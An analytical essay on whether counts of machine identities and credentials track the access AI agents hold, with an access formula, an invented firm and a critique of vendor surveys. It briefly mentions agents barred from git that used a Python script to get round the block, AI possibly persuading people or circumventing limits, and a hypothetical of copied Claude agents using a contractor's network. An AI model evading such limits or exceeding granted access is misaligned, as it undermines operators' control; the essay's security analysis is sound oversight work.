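# Counts of machine identities and credentials as a measure of the access held by AI

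## What machine identities are and how AI agents get access

A machine identity is an account or credential that identifies a piece of software, rather than a person, to a computer system. Companies have long relied on them. For example, a program that copies files to a backup server at night has to sign in, just as an employee does. The security industry usually calls them "non-human identities". Companies that sell security products have published ratios ranging from 17 to 40,000 machine identities for each human one, and they often name AI agents as one cause of these numbers. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools and accounts. Do such counts, taken together with the privileges and lifetimes of the identities, track the access that AI agents hold, or do they mostly measure automation that companies would run without AI?

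People who worry about losing control of AI systems have a reason to want a measure of AI access. An AI with aims that its operators do not share can do harm only through the systems and people it can reach, so its access partly limits the damage it can do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, divide that reach into affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, and permissions, meaning its authorisations to use them. For example, a system might be able to open a social media site and read the posts but lack permission to publish any. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting both to what the task needs, because operators can restrict access today, while researchers disagree about which AI capabilities would lead to a loss of control, and at what level. They expect such limits to reduce both the risk and the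 severity of harm, though they base this on argument rather than measurement, and they concede that a more advanced system might persuade people to grant more access or find a way round the limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists permissions among the features of a deployment that influence how severe a loss of control could be. Access is hard to observe directly because it is spread across cloud platforms, code repositories and business applications, each with its own rules, and because it changes. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an agent approved for reading a calendar that later gains an email or payment tool, which extends its reach without any change to its code. Identities are much easier to count, which makes the count a tempting proxy for access.

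### How software signs in

When a program sends a request to another system, that system first authenticates the program, which means verifying its identity, and then checks whether that identity is authorised to do what the request involves.

When the backup program needs to read the payroll folder, it sends the file server a request and a credential, which is a password, key, token or certificate that proves an identity to a system. The server authenticates the program by matching the credential to an account in its records. It then decides whether to authorise the request by checking the account's permissions. A permission is a right to do one thing to a resource, such as reading a file or deleting a database, and it may attach to the account itself or to a role the account holds, such as "backup operator". The account has permission to read the payroll folder, so the server sends the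 files and logs the access under the account's name. If the program had asked to delete the folder, authentication would still have succeeded, but authorisation would have failed because the account doesn't have that permission.

The backup program's account is a service account, an account created for a program instead of a person. It has a name, a credential and a set of permissions. Because it doesn't belong to an employee, there is no resignation to prompt someone to close it.

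An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with its requests to a service's API (application programming interface, the set of requests the service accepts from other programs). A restaurant's website that shows a street map sends such a key to the mapping company, which uses it to identify the customer to bill. Anyone who holds the string can use it, and the mapping company cannot tell the restaurant's website from a thief. Surapani and colleagues also describe static API keys as coarse, because a key tends to open a whole account or service, and as awkward to withdraw, because someone has to do it by hand.

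OAuth is a standard for granting access without sharing a password. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), it grew out of users' need to let one service reach resources held in another. For example, someone ordering photo prints clicks a button that allows the print shop to read their online album. The company that hosts the album then issues the shop an OAuth token, a credential that carries a scope (such as "read photographs") and usually an expiry time. OAuth deals with authorisation. OpenID Connect, a companion standard built on it, adds tokens that identify the user, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

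A certificate is a file that ties a name to a cryptographic key until a fixed date and is signed by an issuer that others trust. A bank's website sends one each time a customer's browser connects, and the browser uses it to check that it has reached the real site for the bank's web address. Programs inside a company can use certificates to check one another's identity in the same way.

A workload identity is an identity issued to a running program or container (a packaged program that runs isolated from other programs), usually by a cloud platform. The platform checks what the program is and where it is running, then gives it a short-lived credential, so nobody needs to store a password in the program. If an online shop starts forty extra copies of its checkout program for a sale, the platform can issue an identity to each copy, and all forty identities expire soon after the sale ends.

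Service accounts and workload identities are accounts, while keys, tokens and certificates are credentials that software presents to use an account. The industry calls both "machine identities", so one program can appear in a company's records once or several times.

### Five routes to access

AI agents sign in with the same kinds of credentials as other software. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) observe in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind OpenID Connect, that to a service, an agent is one more client application. Surapani and colleagues contrast a conventional service account, which runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, with an agent, which turns a goal into a series of calls and picks its tools as it goes. The full extent of a permission therefore matters more for an agent. A backup program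 with the right to delete files deletes only where its code specifies, while an agent with the same right may delete wherever its model's output directs.

The tidiest arrangement is to give the agent its own identity. An administrator registers it in the company's directory of accounts, recording its owner, purpose and permissions, and the agent signs in under its own name. Products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID already support this. South and colleagues also describe a draft extension to SCIM, the standard companies use to open and close accounts across many applications at once, that would add a type of record just for agents. Registering an agent this way adds one machine identity to the company's records, and the record can show that it belongs to an agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 21.9% for organisations that treat agents as independent identities,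 which suggests that most companies do not work this way.

An agent running on a company's cloud servers can get a workload identity, like any other program there. This creates a new machine identity, or perhaps a great many, since a single agent configuration may run as thousands of copies at once. The identity record describes the container the agent runs in. It shows that a trusted process is running but, as Otsuka and colleagues stress, gives no assurance about what that process will do next. Unless somebody adds a label, the agent's entry looks the same as a checkout program's. South and colleagues think the most likely near-term pattern is that companies will add such labels (the agent's model, provider and version) to the kind of identity they already give to services.

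Giving an agent an existing shared service account is often quicker than creating a new identity for it. For example, someone on a finance team might paste the key for the account that runs its reporting scripts into the agent's settings. This adds no new machine identity, and the database log shows the reporting account reading tables, as it did before. If the agent needs a permission that the account lacks, an administrator may well add it. That expands the access of the agent and every script using the account, but the number of identities stays the same.

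A shared account used in this way is a borrowed identity, and so is a person's own login. A browser session is the clearest example. After an employee signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a small file called a cookie, which the browser sends with every later request so that the employee doesn't have to type the password again. If an agent operates the browser, its requests carry the cookie too. Claude Code, the coding agent described in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, can connect to the user's Chrome browser and share its login state. Anthropic gives Gmail, Google Docs and Notion as examples of applications that the agent can then use without an API connection. At a login page, it stops and asks the user to sign in. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes some limits: users can approve one site at a time, and administrators can list the sites that the agent may or may not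 visit. But these limits are settings in a browser extension. The company's identity records show nothing new, and the websites attribute the agent's actions to the employee. South and colleagues call it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's own.

The remaining route is an OAuth grant to an outside app. For example, an employee connects an AI meeting assistant to the company's calendar and email by clicking through a consent page like the one the print shop's customer saw. The email provider then issues a token to the assistant's maker. The provider keeps an entry for the app and the grant, but a count of machine identities that covers only accounts the company created for itself will leave it out. Even the entry may not show that an AI model is choosing the app's actions.

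This route can also inflate a count. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, has used a procedure that lets any client register itself with a server and receive credentials. South and colleagues warn that this creates a large number of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or company. They would prefer tokens that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent exercising it, so that a log could distinguish the two. At present, they write, services often record an agent's call as if the user had made it.

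### One agent on one laptop

A developer may have one human identity in a company's directory but several credentials on their laptop. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists what a coding agent commonly inherits from a developer's machine: an SSH key (a cryptographic key for signing in to other computers and to code repositories), an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub, a saved profile for a cloud platform, and a token for publishing software packages. If the company counts these credentials, it was already counting them before the developer started using an agent.

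When a developer starts a coding agent in a project folder, the operating system runs it under the developer's user account, as it would a text editor, so the agent gets the developer's rights on that machine. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) make the same point about coding agents in general and add that an agent on a personal laptop could find and use the secrets stored there.

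The developer asks the agent to repair a failing test and upload the result. The agent reads the code, edits two files and runs the tests. It then runs git, the standard program for tracking and sharing changes to code, which signs in to GitHub with the developer's SSH key. GitHub recognises the key, confirms that its owner may write to the repository, accepts the change and records it under the developer's name. To read an error log in cloud storage, the agent runs the cloud platform's command-line program, which uses the saved profile, so the cloud platform also identifies the agent as the developer. The agent gets this access without breaking into anything. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes the same mechanism for an agent in a container, where any command the agent runs can read keys kept in the environment (the settings that a system passes to each program it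 starts). Add-ons can extend the access. Many of the "skills" that users install to teach an agent new tasks run directly on the user's machine, and *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that these gain access to the files where developers usually keep their keys, without anyone approving access to each key.

A developer can start using an AI agent without changing the company's count of human or machine identities, even though the agent picks its own actions and can reach nearly everything the developer can reach from the command line. The agent's connection to the AI model need not add a machine identity, because the developer can sign in to the model's provider with a personal account. If the developer used an API key instead, the count would rise by one, but the new entry would record access to the model, not to the company's code or cloud storage.

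A developer can narrow an agent's access by approving each command before it runs. Vyskočil and colleagues accept that this works as long as the developer really checks, but they expect most developers to choose "allow all" eventually. Lists of forbidden commands are less reliable. They mention reports of agents that were barred from running git and used a Python script to reach the same functions. A count of identities is the same whether these controls work or fail.

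A safer arrangement can even increase the count. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that in the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's own servers, the user's git credentials stay outside the sealed environment in which the agent works. The agent's copy of git uses a separate, narrow credential to sign in to an intermediary program, which checks each request before passing it on, for example to confirm that the agent is uploading only to the agreed branch of the code. This adds a credential but reduces the agent's access. Ganesan proposes going further, in a design not yet fully built, by giving each agent a separate hardware-protected key for each service and limiting it to actions that a named person has signed for. An agent that works with six services would then add six machine identities but have far less access than the agent on the laptop, which added none.

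## What a count would have to do to measure AI access

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) argues that AI governance has a blind spot, "the machine identities that AI systems use to act", and to show its size, it cites a ratio of more than 80 machine identities to each human one. That ratio covers service accounts, API tokens and automated workflows as well as AI agents. The paper also blames "a single ungoverned automated agent" for the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update to a security product crashed computers around the world. The program that delivered the update had very wide access, but no AI model chose what it did. Drawing a conclusion about AI from a count like this also requires knowing which identities an AI directs, what they can reach, and how much access AI gets through people's logins, which the count leaves out.

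### A formula for AI access

The following formula combines these quantities:

A = Σ cᵢ·rᵢ + B

A is the total access that AI holds in an organisation. The letter i stands for each machine identity in turn, and Σ means "add up the results for all of them".

The number cᵢ, from 0 to 1, measures how far an AI directs identity i. It is 0 for the account of a nightly backup program and 1 for an account that an agent can use at any time. If a person has to approve some of the agent's actions, cᵢ is in between. An account that an agent shares with a few old scripts still scores close to 1, because the scripts don't limit what the agent could do with it.

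The weight rᵢ expresses how much identity i can reach. There is no agreed unit, so let an ordinary employee's login have a weight of 1. According to Google Cloud, a service account with no roles and no access to any resource is of little value to an attacker, so its weight would be close to 0. But some Google services create a default account that may be able to read and modify everything in a project, which is a customer's grouping of cloud resources. The weight also has to include what an identity can reach through other accounts. Google Cloud describes chains in which an account in one project can impersonate an account in a second, and through it an account in a third, gaining permissions along the way. A setting called domain-wide delegation lets one service account act as any user of a company's email and documents, including administrators. In a firm of 1,000 people, that account could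 weigh hundreds of times as much as an employee's login.

An identity adds to A only if both its r and its c are above 0. CrowdStrike's updater had a very large r but a c of 0, so it would add nothing to A, however much damage it could do.

B is the access that AI gets through people's logins. It is the same kind of sum, but over human identities instead of machine ones.

If the organisation has N machine identities, the formula can also take this form:

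A = N × (mean of c·r) + B

The mean of c·r is the average AI access per machine identity. The count N therefore tracks A only if that mean stays steady and B is small or changes in proportion to N.

The average c and the average r are not enough to determine the mean of c·r. Suppose that agents run 1% of a company's machine identities and that the average weight of all its identities is 1. If the agents' accounts also average 1, the mean of c·r is 0.01. If they weigh 20 each, the mean is 0.2, so AI access is twenty times as large for the same count. Weights can easily differ by that much, since permissions tend to be concentrated in a small share of accounts.

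Estimating the level of AI access from a count requires knowing the mean access per identity. A count of 90,000 machine identities at one company and 50,000 at another implies more AI access at the first only if the average identity carries a similar amount in both, and that average may differ widely between a bank and a games studio. Tracking the trend requires only that the mean stay the same from year to year. A 10% rise in N then implies a 10% rise in the machine part of A, even if nobody knows the mean. For A as a whole to rise by 10%, B must also grow by 10% or be too small to matter.

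But the average c is unlikely to stay constant while companies are adopting agents. A grows faster than N if companies hand existing accounts to agents, which raises the average c, and more slowly than N if they mainly add ordinary automation, which lowers it. A reader who sees only that N has risen cannot tell which has happened.

### Three changes at an invented firm

An invented firm has 1,000 staff and 50,000 machine identities. Agents use 200 of these identities without supervision, so c is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. The 200 have an average weight of 1, although one of them, an account with broad access, has a weight of 30. No employee lets an agent use their login. A is therefore 200, and the mean of c·r is 200 divided by 50,000, or 0.004. The table shows how each of three separate changes would affect the firm.

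| Change | Machine identities | Machine identities per employee | AI access (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 50 | 200 |
| Case 1: more containers and certificates | 90,000 | 90 | 200 |
| Case 2: 500 staff let an agent use their logins | 50,000 | 50 | 450 |
| Case 3: 40 narrow accounts replace a broad one | 50,039 | 50 | 174 |

In Case 1, the firm splits its online shop into small programs that run in containers, and the cloud platform issues 33,000 more workload identities. Another 7,000 identities come from certificates. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a decision by the companies that issue web certificates and the makers of the main browsers, cuts the maximum life of a public website's certificate from 398 days to 47. The limit falls to 200 days in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 (UW–Madison, *SSL/TLS Certificate*, 2025). Under the 47-day limit,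 a firm that used to renew 1,000 certificates once a year will have to renew each about eight times a year. If its inventory lists every certificate issued during the year, the total goes from 1,000 to 8,000, although the number valid on any one day hardly changes.

The forum made the change because the details in a certificate become less reliable as it ages and because the system for cancelling certificates before they expire works poorly. Neither reason concerns AI. The invented firm's count still rises by 80%, while the mean of c·r falls to about 0.0022 and AI access does not change.

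In Case 2, 500 employees let an agent work through their browser sessions or command lines, as the developer with the laptop did. Suppose c is only 0.5 for these logins because the employees approve some of the agent's actions. B rises from 0 to 250, and A more than doubles. The count stays at 50,000 because the firm has not opened any new accounts or issued any new keys.

B depends on how many people work at the firm and how many of them use agents this way. Neither depends much on the number of containers, so there is no reason to expect B to rise and fall with N. Dividing the count by the number of staff can make it a worse measure. If the firm hired another 100 people and each of them let an agent use their login, B would rise while the machine-to-human ratio fell from 50 to about 45. If it dismissed 200 people instead, the ratio would rise to 62.5 without any change in the machine identities.

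In case 3, 40 agents share the broad account. An administrator replaces it with a separate account for each agent, which has only the permissions that agent needs and a weight of 0.1. The count rises by 39, but AI access falls by 26, because the new accounts weigh 4 in total and the old one weighed 30. Even a count restricted to identities that agents run would rise, from 200 to 239.

AI access falls here because the shared account held permissions that none of the 40 agents needed. This is a common problem with shared accounts. Google Cloud warns that as the programs using an account diverge, the account may need access to more and more resources. According to its *Choose the best way to use and authenticate service accounts*, some programs may fail if the account can reach only what every program needs, but some may get too much access if it can reach whatever any of them needs. If the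 administrator had divided the old permissions among the 40 new accounts without dropping any, each agent would have been able to reach far less than before. The weights would still have added up to 30, though, and A would not have changed, because the formula counts a shared account's reach once, however many agents use it.

### Why good security practice can raise the count

Splitting up shared accounts is standard advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that developers build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. One reason is that an attacker who steals keys shared by several agents can pose as a trusted agent. The guidance also recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict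 limits on what one may hand to another. CyberScoop reports that the agencies also want agents to use short-lived credentials. A company that follows all of this advice will have more agents, more identities and more credentials issued each year, with less access behind each one.

The same holds for ordinary software. Google Cloud recommends a dedicated service account for each application. If parts of an application need different access, it suggests giving each part its own account and adding a supervisor account that requests short-lived tokens for the others. An application with three parts then has four accounts instead of one. The supervisor account needs a high weight in the count because it can get a token for any of the others, and the safety of the arrangement depends on how well the firm protects that account.

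Other good practices lower the count, or raise it without any change in the systems. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* advises companies to reduce the number of keys. A firm that follows both pieces of advice will have more accounts and fewer keys, so its total may go up or down depending on whether it counts accounts, keys or both. Google Cloud also recommends disabling an unused account and waiting before deleting it, so an inventory can include accounts that can no longer access anything.

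A company's count will also rise if it searches more thoroughly. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite a model from the security company Permiso in which a company starts by seeing less than 10% of its machine identities and ends the first stage of work seeing over 99%. At the invented firm, that would raise the reported count from under 5,000 to about 49,500 without any new identities being created.

### What happens if the count becomes a target

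Suppose the invented firm's board reads that machine identities are a risk and orders its security team to cut their number. The team could merge 40 agents' accounts into one, which reverses Case 3, or close those accounts and have the agents use employees' logins, as in Case 2. Either step would reduce the count but could easily increase AI access. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

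Kurtz and Krawiecka do not propose a target for the total. Their metrics include the share of AI identities that have a designated owner and the number of long-lived fixed credentials among the riskiest identities, which they want companies to reduce to zero. They also tell companies to check effective permissions as well as the roles assigned on paper, which amounts to finding r. Meeting targets like these by doing something harmful is harder, but still possible. A team can eliminate an agent's fixed credentials by letting the agent use an employee's browser session, and it can give every identity an owner by entering the same manager's name thousands of times.

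### What counts as one agent

Counting AI agents instead of identities would require a rule for telling one agent from another. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates why this is hard with a story set in 2030. Someone accepts an offer from Anthropic's Claude to speed up their home internet. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, which work with models from other companies, and three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The Claudes could be counted as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory.

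Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification that a lawyer might want. "Thin" identification ties an AI's action to the person responsible for it. A credential can help with this if the company records who owns it. "Thick" identification divides AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can give each unit a reason to behave. Arbel and colleagues use an example to show why the division has to be based on goals. Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are happy as long as one of them gets her way, the law has to treat them as a single agent.

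They give six reasons why the units are hard to find. Agents work in swarms, they can copy themselves, and models from different companies cooperate. Some instances last for a single task, while others run for years. A long-running agent may have its model, instructions and memory replaced bit by bit until it is unclear whether it is still the same agent. Researchers also cannot yet read a model's goals from its internal workings, so they have to infer them from its behaviour, which can mislead.

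A count of identities depends on how keys are assigned. If one model runs as 40 copies, the copies might share one key, each copy might have its own, or each copy might have a separate key for each of six services, so the count would be 1, 40 or 240. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) instead uses the prompt that sets up an agent as its unit. It starts the agent many times from the same prompt, asks each copy for its name or role, and calculates the largest share of answers that match a single description. By that standard, 40 copies that all describe themselves the same way might count as one agent, whatever keys they hold.

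The formula avoids part of the problem by adding up identities, so nobody has to count the agents. But the problem returns when someone asks what the agents can do together. If the 40 agents in Case 3 work on unrelated tasks, separate accounts confine each one. If they are copies that share a goal and can pass messages to one another, the group can still reach everything that any member can reach. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a different case, in which other agents come to trust the actions of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in that agent's workflow can then use the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The weight of an identity should arguably include whatever other agents would do at its request, which a list of accounts doesn't show.

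Arbel and colleagues would draw the boundary of an agent around the resources it controls. They propose a legal entity called an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold money and computing power, and an AI would need the corporation's digital certificate to act on its behalf. They predict that the AIs in charge would want to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since any others might misuse the assets, and that each corporation would over time come to behave as one agent with coherent goals. If future AIs did respond to incentives this way, what counts as one agent would be linked to what it controls.

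### The case for using counts anyway

The count's main advantage is that companies can get it from directories and cloud platforms they already run. Security companies also repeat their counts and surveys, which gives a series over time. A rough number that companies report every year may be more useful than a better one that nobody collects, and the other quantities are harder to get. Finding c requires working out which program uses each account and whether an AI model directs it, and Google Cloud notes that its audit logs name the service account but not the application that used it. Finding r requires tracing permissions through roles and chains of impersonation.

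New agents often bring new credentials. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that agent systems hold secrets such as API keys for the tools and services they use, and that some can create sub-agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka regard each sub-agent as an independent identity with its own access. If companies follow the official guidance, part of the count should therefore grow as agents spread, but that part may be very small. If the invented firm doubled its agents' identities from 200 to 400, its count would rise by only 0.4%. If ordinary automation raised or lowered the count by 10% a year, or 5,000 identities, the number of agent identities would have to grow more than twentyfold to produce a change as large.

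The count might also rise alongside AI access because both have the same cause. Companies that move more of their work to the cloud create more workload identities, and they may adopt more agents too. In that case N could be a fair guide to A across many companies, even though most of the identities have nothing to do with AI. This is plausible, but checking it would require measuring A independently. N would also stop tracking A wherever companies added containers without adding agents.

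One could also defend the count as a measure of the access AI might come to hold. Any machine identity could be given to an agent, and an agent that can run code may be able to use accounts that nobody meant to give it. Google Cloud warns that a user who can run code on a virtual machine can reach whatever the machine's service account can reach, even without permission to impersonate that account. The same would apply to an agent. For measuring potential access, c matters much less, but r matters as much as before. In a plain count, an account with no permissions adds as much as one that can act as any user in the company.

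The proxy would work best in a company that gave every agent its own account, gave those accounts similar permissions, and didn't let agents use employees' logins. B would be 0, and the number of agent accounts would closely track AI access. The total number of machine identities would still depend mostly on the number of containers and certificates, unless agents made up a large share of the total.

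## Surveys that ask managers for the ratio

*2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives an average of 109 machine identities for every human one and attributes 79 of the 109 to AI agents. If AI agents do hold most of the average organisation's machine identities, counting the identities would come close to counting the agents. However, these figures come from managers who answered a questionnaire, and other surveys of similar managers have produced very different ratios.

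### How the survey arrived at 109 to 1

The survey used to belong to CyberArk, which sells software for controlling who and what can sign in to a company's systems. Vanson Bourne, the market research firm that carries it out, says in *2025 Identity Security Landscape* (2025) that it has worked on the survey since 2018. CyberArk's *Massive Growth of Digital Identities Is Driving Rise in Cybersecurity Debt* (2022) reported a ratio of 45 machine identities to 1 human, based on answers from 1,750 IT security decision-makers in 12 countries. CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) reported 82 to 1, based on 2,600 respondents in 20 countries, all at organisations with at least 500 employees. CyberArk then became part of Palo Alto Networks, which paid for the 2026 edition. Vanson Bourne questioned 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers for that edition in March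 and April 2026, in the same 20 countries.

About 35% of the 2026 respondents were C-level executives and another 51% were senior managers. Roughly 41 people, or 1.4%, were not managers. Most respondents worked in general IT and about a third in IT security. Fewer than 8% worked in DevOps or platform operations, the teams that usually run a company's containers and so see many of its workload identities being created.

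Palo Alto Networks prints the wording of ten of its questions, but not the one that produced the ratio. The company also does not show how widely the answers varied. A footnote to CyberArk's 2022 release suggests that the survey collects estimates. CyberArk reported that the average staff member has more than 30 digital identities, and according to the footnote, respondents estimated how many applications and accounts each person used outside any shared login.

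The ratio also depends on whether machine identities are compared with people or with people's identities. Palo Alto Networks writes in one place of 109 machine identities "for every human" and in another of machine identities outnumbering human identities by 109 to 1. If each employee has 30 identities, 109 machine identities per employee is fewer than 4 per human identity, while 109 per human identity is more than 3,000 per employee. Two respondents at the same company who read the question differently could give answers that differ by a factor of 30.

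The questionnaire may also have offered ranges for the ratio, as it did for the share of staff with access to the organisation's data. For that question, respondents picked one of ten bands, from under 11% to over 90%, and averaging the midpoints of those bands gives the published figure of 42%. The top band has a midpoint because percentages stop at 100, but ratios have no upper limit. If the highest choice was something like "more than 100 to 1", the average would depend on whether Vanson Bourne treated it as 150 or as 500.

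### What is left without the agents

Subtracting the 79 AI agents from the 109 machine identities per human identity leaves 30 of all other kinds combined: service accounts, workload identities, keys, tokens and certificates. A year earlier, CyberArk had reported 82 machine identities of all kinds per human identity. If the non-agent figure was also 30 then, 52 of those 82 were already AI agents in early 2025. That is hard to believe, because in the same release CyberArk described worries about manipulation and sensitive access as obstacles to adopting agents. If hardly any of the 82 were agents, the number of other machine identities per human identity fell by up to 63% in a year.

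Growth in human identities could explain some of the fall, since it would lower the ratio even if no machine accounts were closed. CyberArk's respondents in 2025 expected human identities to double that year. If they did, 30 ordinary machine identities per human identity in 2026 would equal 60 for each human identity that existed a year earlier, still well below 82. The same respondents also expected machine identities to double, which would have left the ratio unchanged.

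Nothing else in the 2026 answers points to a fall in ordinary automation. When asked what would drive the growth in identities over the next 12 months, 49% of respondents chose machine identities, 49% chose AI and large language models, and 41% chose more cloud applications. Shorter-lived certificates also raise the count, at least where companies count each renewal.

The ratio of 79 agents per human identity is also very high. A firm with 1,000 staff would have 79,000 agents if each person had one identity, and more if they had several. Palo Alto Networks reports that 99% of organisations use AI agents, but an organisation can use agents without having 79 for each member of staff. Studies that count agents directly provide an independent check on the ratio.

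Respondents also expected human identities to grow by 56% over the next year, compared with 85% for AI agents and 77% for machine identities. A firm of 1,000 people is very unlikely to hire 560 more in a year. The forecast makes more sense if human identities include the accounts of contractors and customers, or several accounts for each employee, but then the figure of 109 is not the number of machine identities per employee. The forecast also makes sense if many respondents just meant that they expected everything to grow a lot.

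The survey has also asked about access, in different terms each time. The last column of the table shows the ratio multiplied by the share of machine identities that respondents said had access.

| Edition | Machine identities per human identity | Share with access | Number with access per human identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 45 | 68% (sensitive data and assets) | 31 |
| 2025 | 82 | 42% (privileged or sensitive access) | 34 |
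| 2026 | 109 | 40% (organisational data) | 44 |

Between 2022 and 2026 the ratio rose by 142%, while the number of machine identities with access rose by about 42%. The comparison is rough, because "organisational data" is a broader term than "privileged access" and because multiplying the average ratio by the average share with access is accurate only if companies with high ratios have typical shares. If the answers are anywhere near right, the average machine identity had access to less in 2026 than in 2022, so the count did not track access, which it can do only while the average access per identity stays steady.

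Comparisons of national results have the same problem. CyberArk's *Machine identities* (2025) reported 79 machine identities per human identity in Australia and 82 worldwide, but only 32% of the Australian machine identities had privileged or sensitive access, compared with 42% worldwide. Australia therefore had about 25 machine identities with such access per human identity, 27% fewer than the worldwide figure of about 34, although the overall ratios differed by only 4%.

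In 2026, respondents said that 40% of AI agents had access to organisational data, the same share as for machine identities generally. If that is correct, about 47 of the 79 agents per human identity cannot reach any of the organisation's data. Some useful agents might not need to, such as a chatbot that answers questions from the public. But it would be odd if most agents were like that, so it is unclear what respondents were counting.

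### What could explain the 79

Palo Alto Networks describes AI agents as software that can reason, act and call tools with little human involvement. But its question about security controls divides agents into autonomous, conversational and generative types, and its examples include agents that summarise meetings. A respondent could reasonably count every chatbot, or every employee's copy of an assistant. Suppose a firm gives 1,000 people an AI assistant in each of 20 applications. Counting each copy gives 20,000 agents, or 20 per person, even if they all work through the employees' own logins and the firm has created no new accounts. In IT Brew's *Leaders overestimate their organizations’ handle on machine identities* (2026), Dwayne McDaniel of the security company GitGuardian argues that all AI counts as a non-human identity because it is a process running on hardware, which would make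 a running model a machine identity whether or not it has an account.

Some of the 79 may be old accounts that managers now count as AI. Palo Alto Networks writes that companies are adding AI "brains" to service accounts and other machine identities. When a company gives an agent the account of a scheduling script, a manager may move that account from one category to the other. AI access would then have increased, but the total number of identities would stay the same. For such moves to explain the whole drop from 82 ordinary identities to 30, companies would have had to hand nearly two-thirds of their machine accounts to AI within about a year. Palo Alto Networks cautions that "not every machine identity is suddenly agentic", so relabelling probably explains only part of the drop.

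The questionnaire or the sample may have changed. Vanson Bourne says that it and CyberArk chose which questions to "keep, adjust or replace" for the 2025 edition. Palo Alto Networks' list of machine identities in 2026 ends with "and now AI agents", which may mean that the company asked about agents separately for the first time. If so, managers may have added agents to a total that already included some of them, or lowered their figure for everything else to compensate. CyberArk also limited its 2025 sample to organisations with at least 500 employees, whereas Palo Alto Networks describes its 2026 sample by revenue, starting at $10.1 million. A company with revenue that low would rarely employ 500 people. If smaller firms were included, they could have raised the average ratio, because a small firm may run many containers and cloud services with few staff.

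A few very large answers could also raise an average like this. If 90 of 100 companies have 10 machine identities per human identity and the other 10 have 1,000, the average is 109, although no company has a ratio close to that. The few national figures count slightly against this explanation. The Story Thailand reports a 2026 ratio of 107 to 1 for Singapore, and the Australian figure was close to the average in 2025. A few very large answers would probably have made the national averages differ more. But two countries are not much evidence, and answer bands with a fixed top value would keep the averages close together however much the companies differed.

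Most of all, the managers may not have known the ratio. Unless their company has a complete inventory, managers have to answer from a partial list, a rough sense of scale or a number they have read somewhere. Any of the other explanations could also apply, and the published results are not enough to separate them.

### Other surveys, other ratios

ConductorOne, which sells software for managing access, surveyed 508 IT and security leaders at US organisations with more than 1,000 employees for its *2026 Future of Identity Report* (2026). Only 47% said that machine identities outnumbered human users in their organisation. The rest presumably thought that they did not, or could not tell. The average ratio could still be 109 if, for example, 47 out of 100 companies had a ratio of about 230 and the other 53 had a ratio of 1, but a distribution with nothing in between would be strange.

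The software company ManageEngine surveyed 515 identity and security professionals in the United States and Canada in October 2025, all at organisations with annual revenue above $100 million. Nearly half reported ratios above 100 to 1, according to Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure*. This conflicts with the answers from another group of managers, nearly half of whom put the ratio above 1 to 1. Differences in what the respondents counted, or in how well they could guess, explain a gap that wide more easily than real differences between the companies do.

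ManageEngine (2026) counts service accounts, bots, certificates, agents and large language models as non-human identities. Including the models is unusual, since a model needs an account only if it signs in to something. The company also announced that enterprises manage 100 times as many machine identities as human ones, and *Identity Security Outlook 2026* (2026) describes more than 100 to 1 as the "enterprise baseline". If nearly half of the respondents were above 100 to 1, the typical company was at or below that ratio and did not meet the baseline. ManageEngine adds that a few sectors approach 500 to 1. It divided its respondents among 12 sectors, most with about 8% of the sample, so each of those ratios may rest on the answers of about 40 people.

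Omada, another seller of identity software, does print its question. *The State of Identity Governance 2026* (2026) asked 577 people at US companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees for the "approximate ratio" of non-human to human identities. Omada summarised the answers in its press release, saying that machine identities outnumber human ones in most organisations, "often by factors of 50:1 or more". "Most" applies only to machine identities outnumbering human ones, so the release does not show that the typical company has reached 50 to 1. Even the claim that machine identities are in the majority at most companies conflicts with ConductorOne's 47%.

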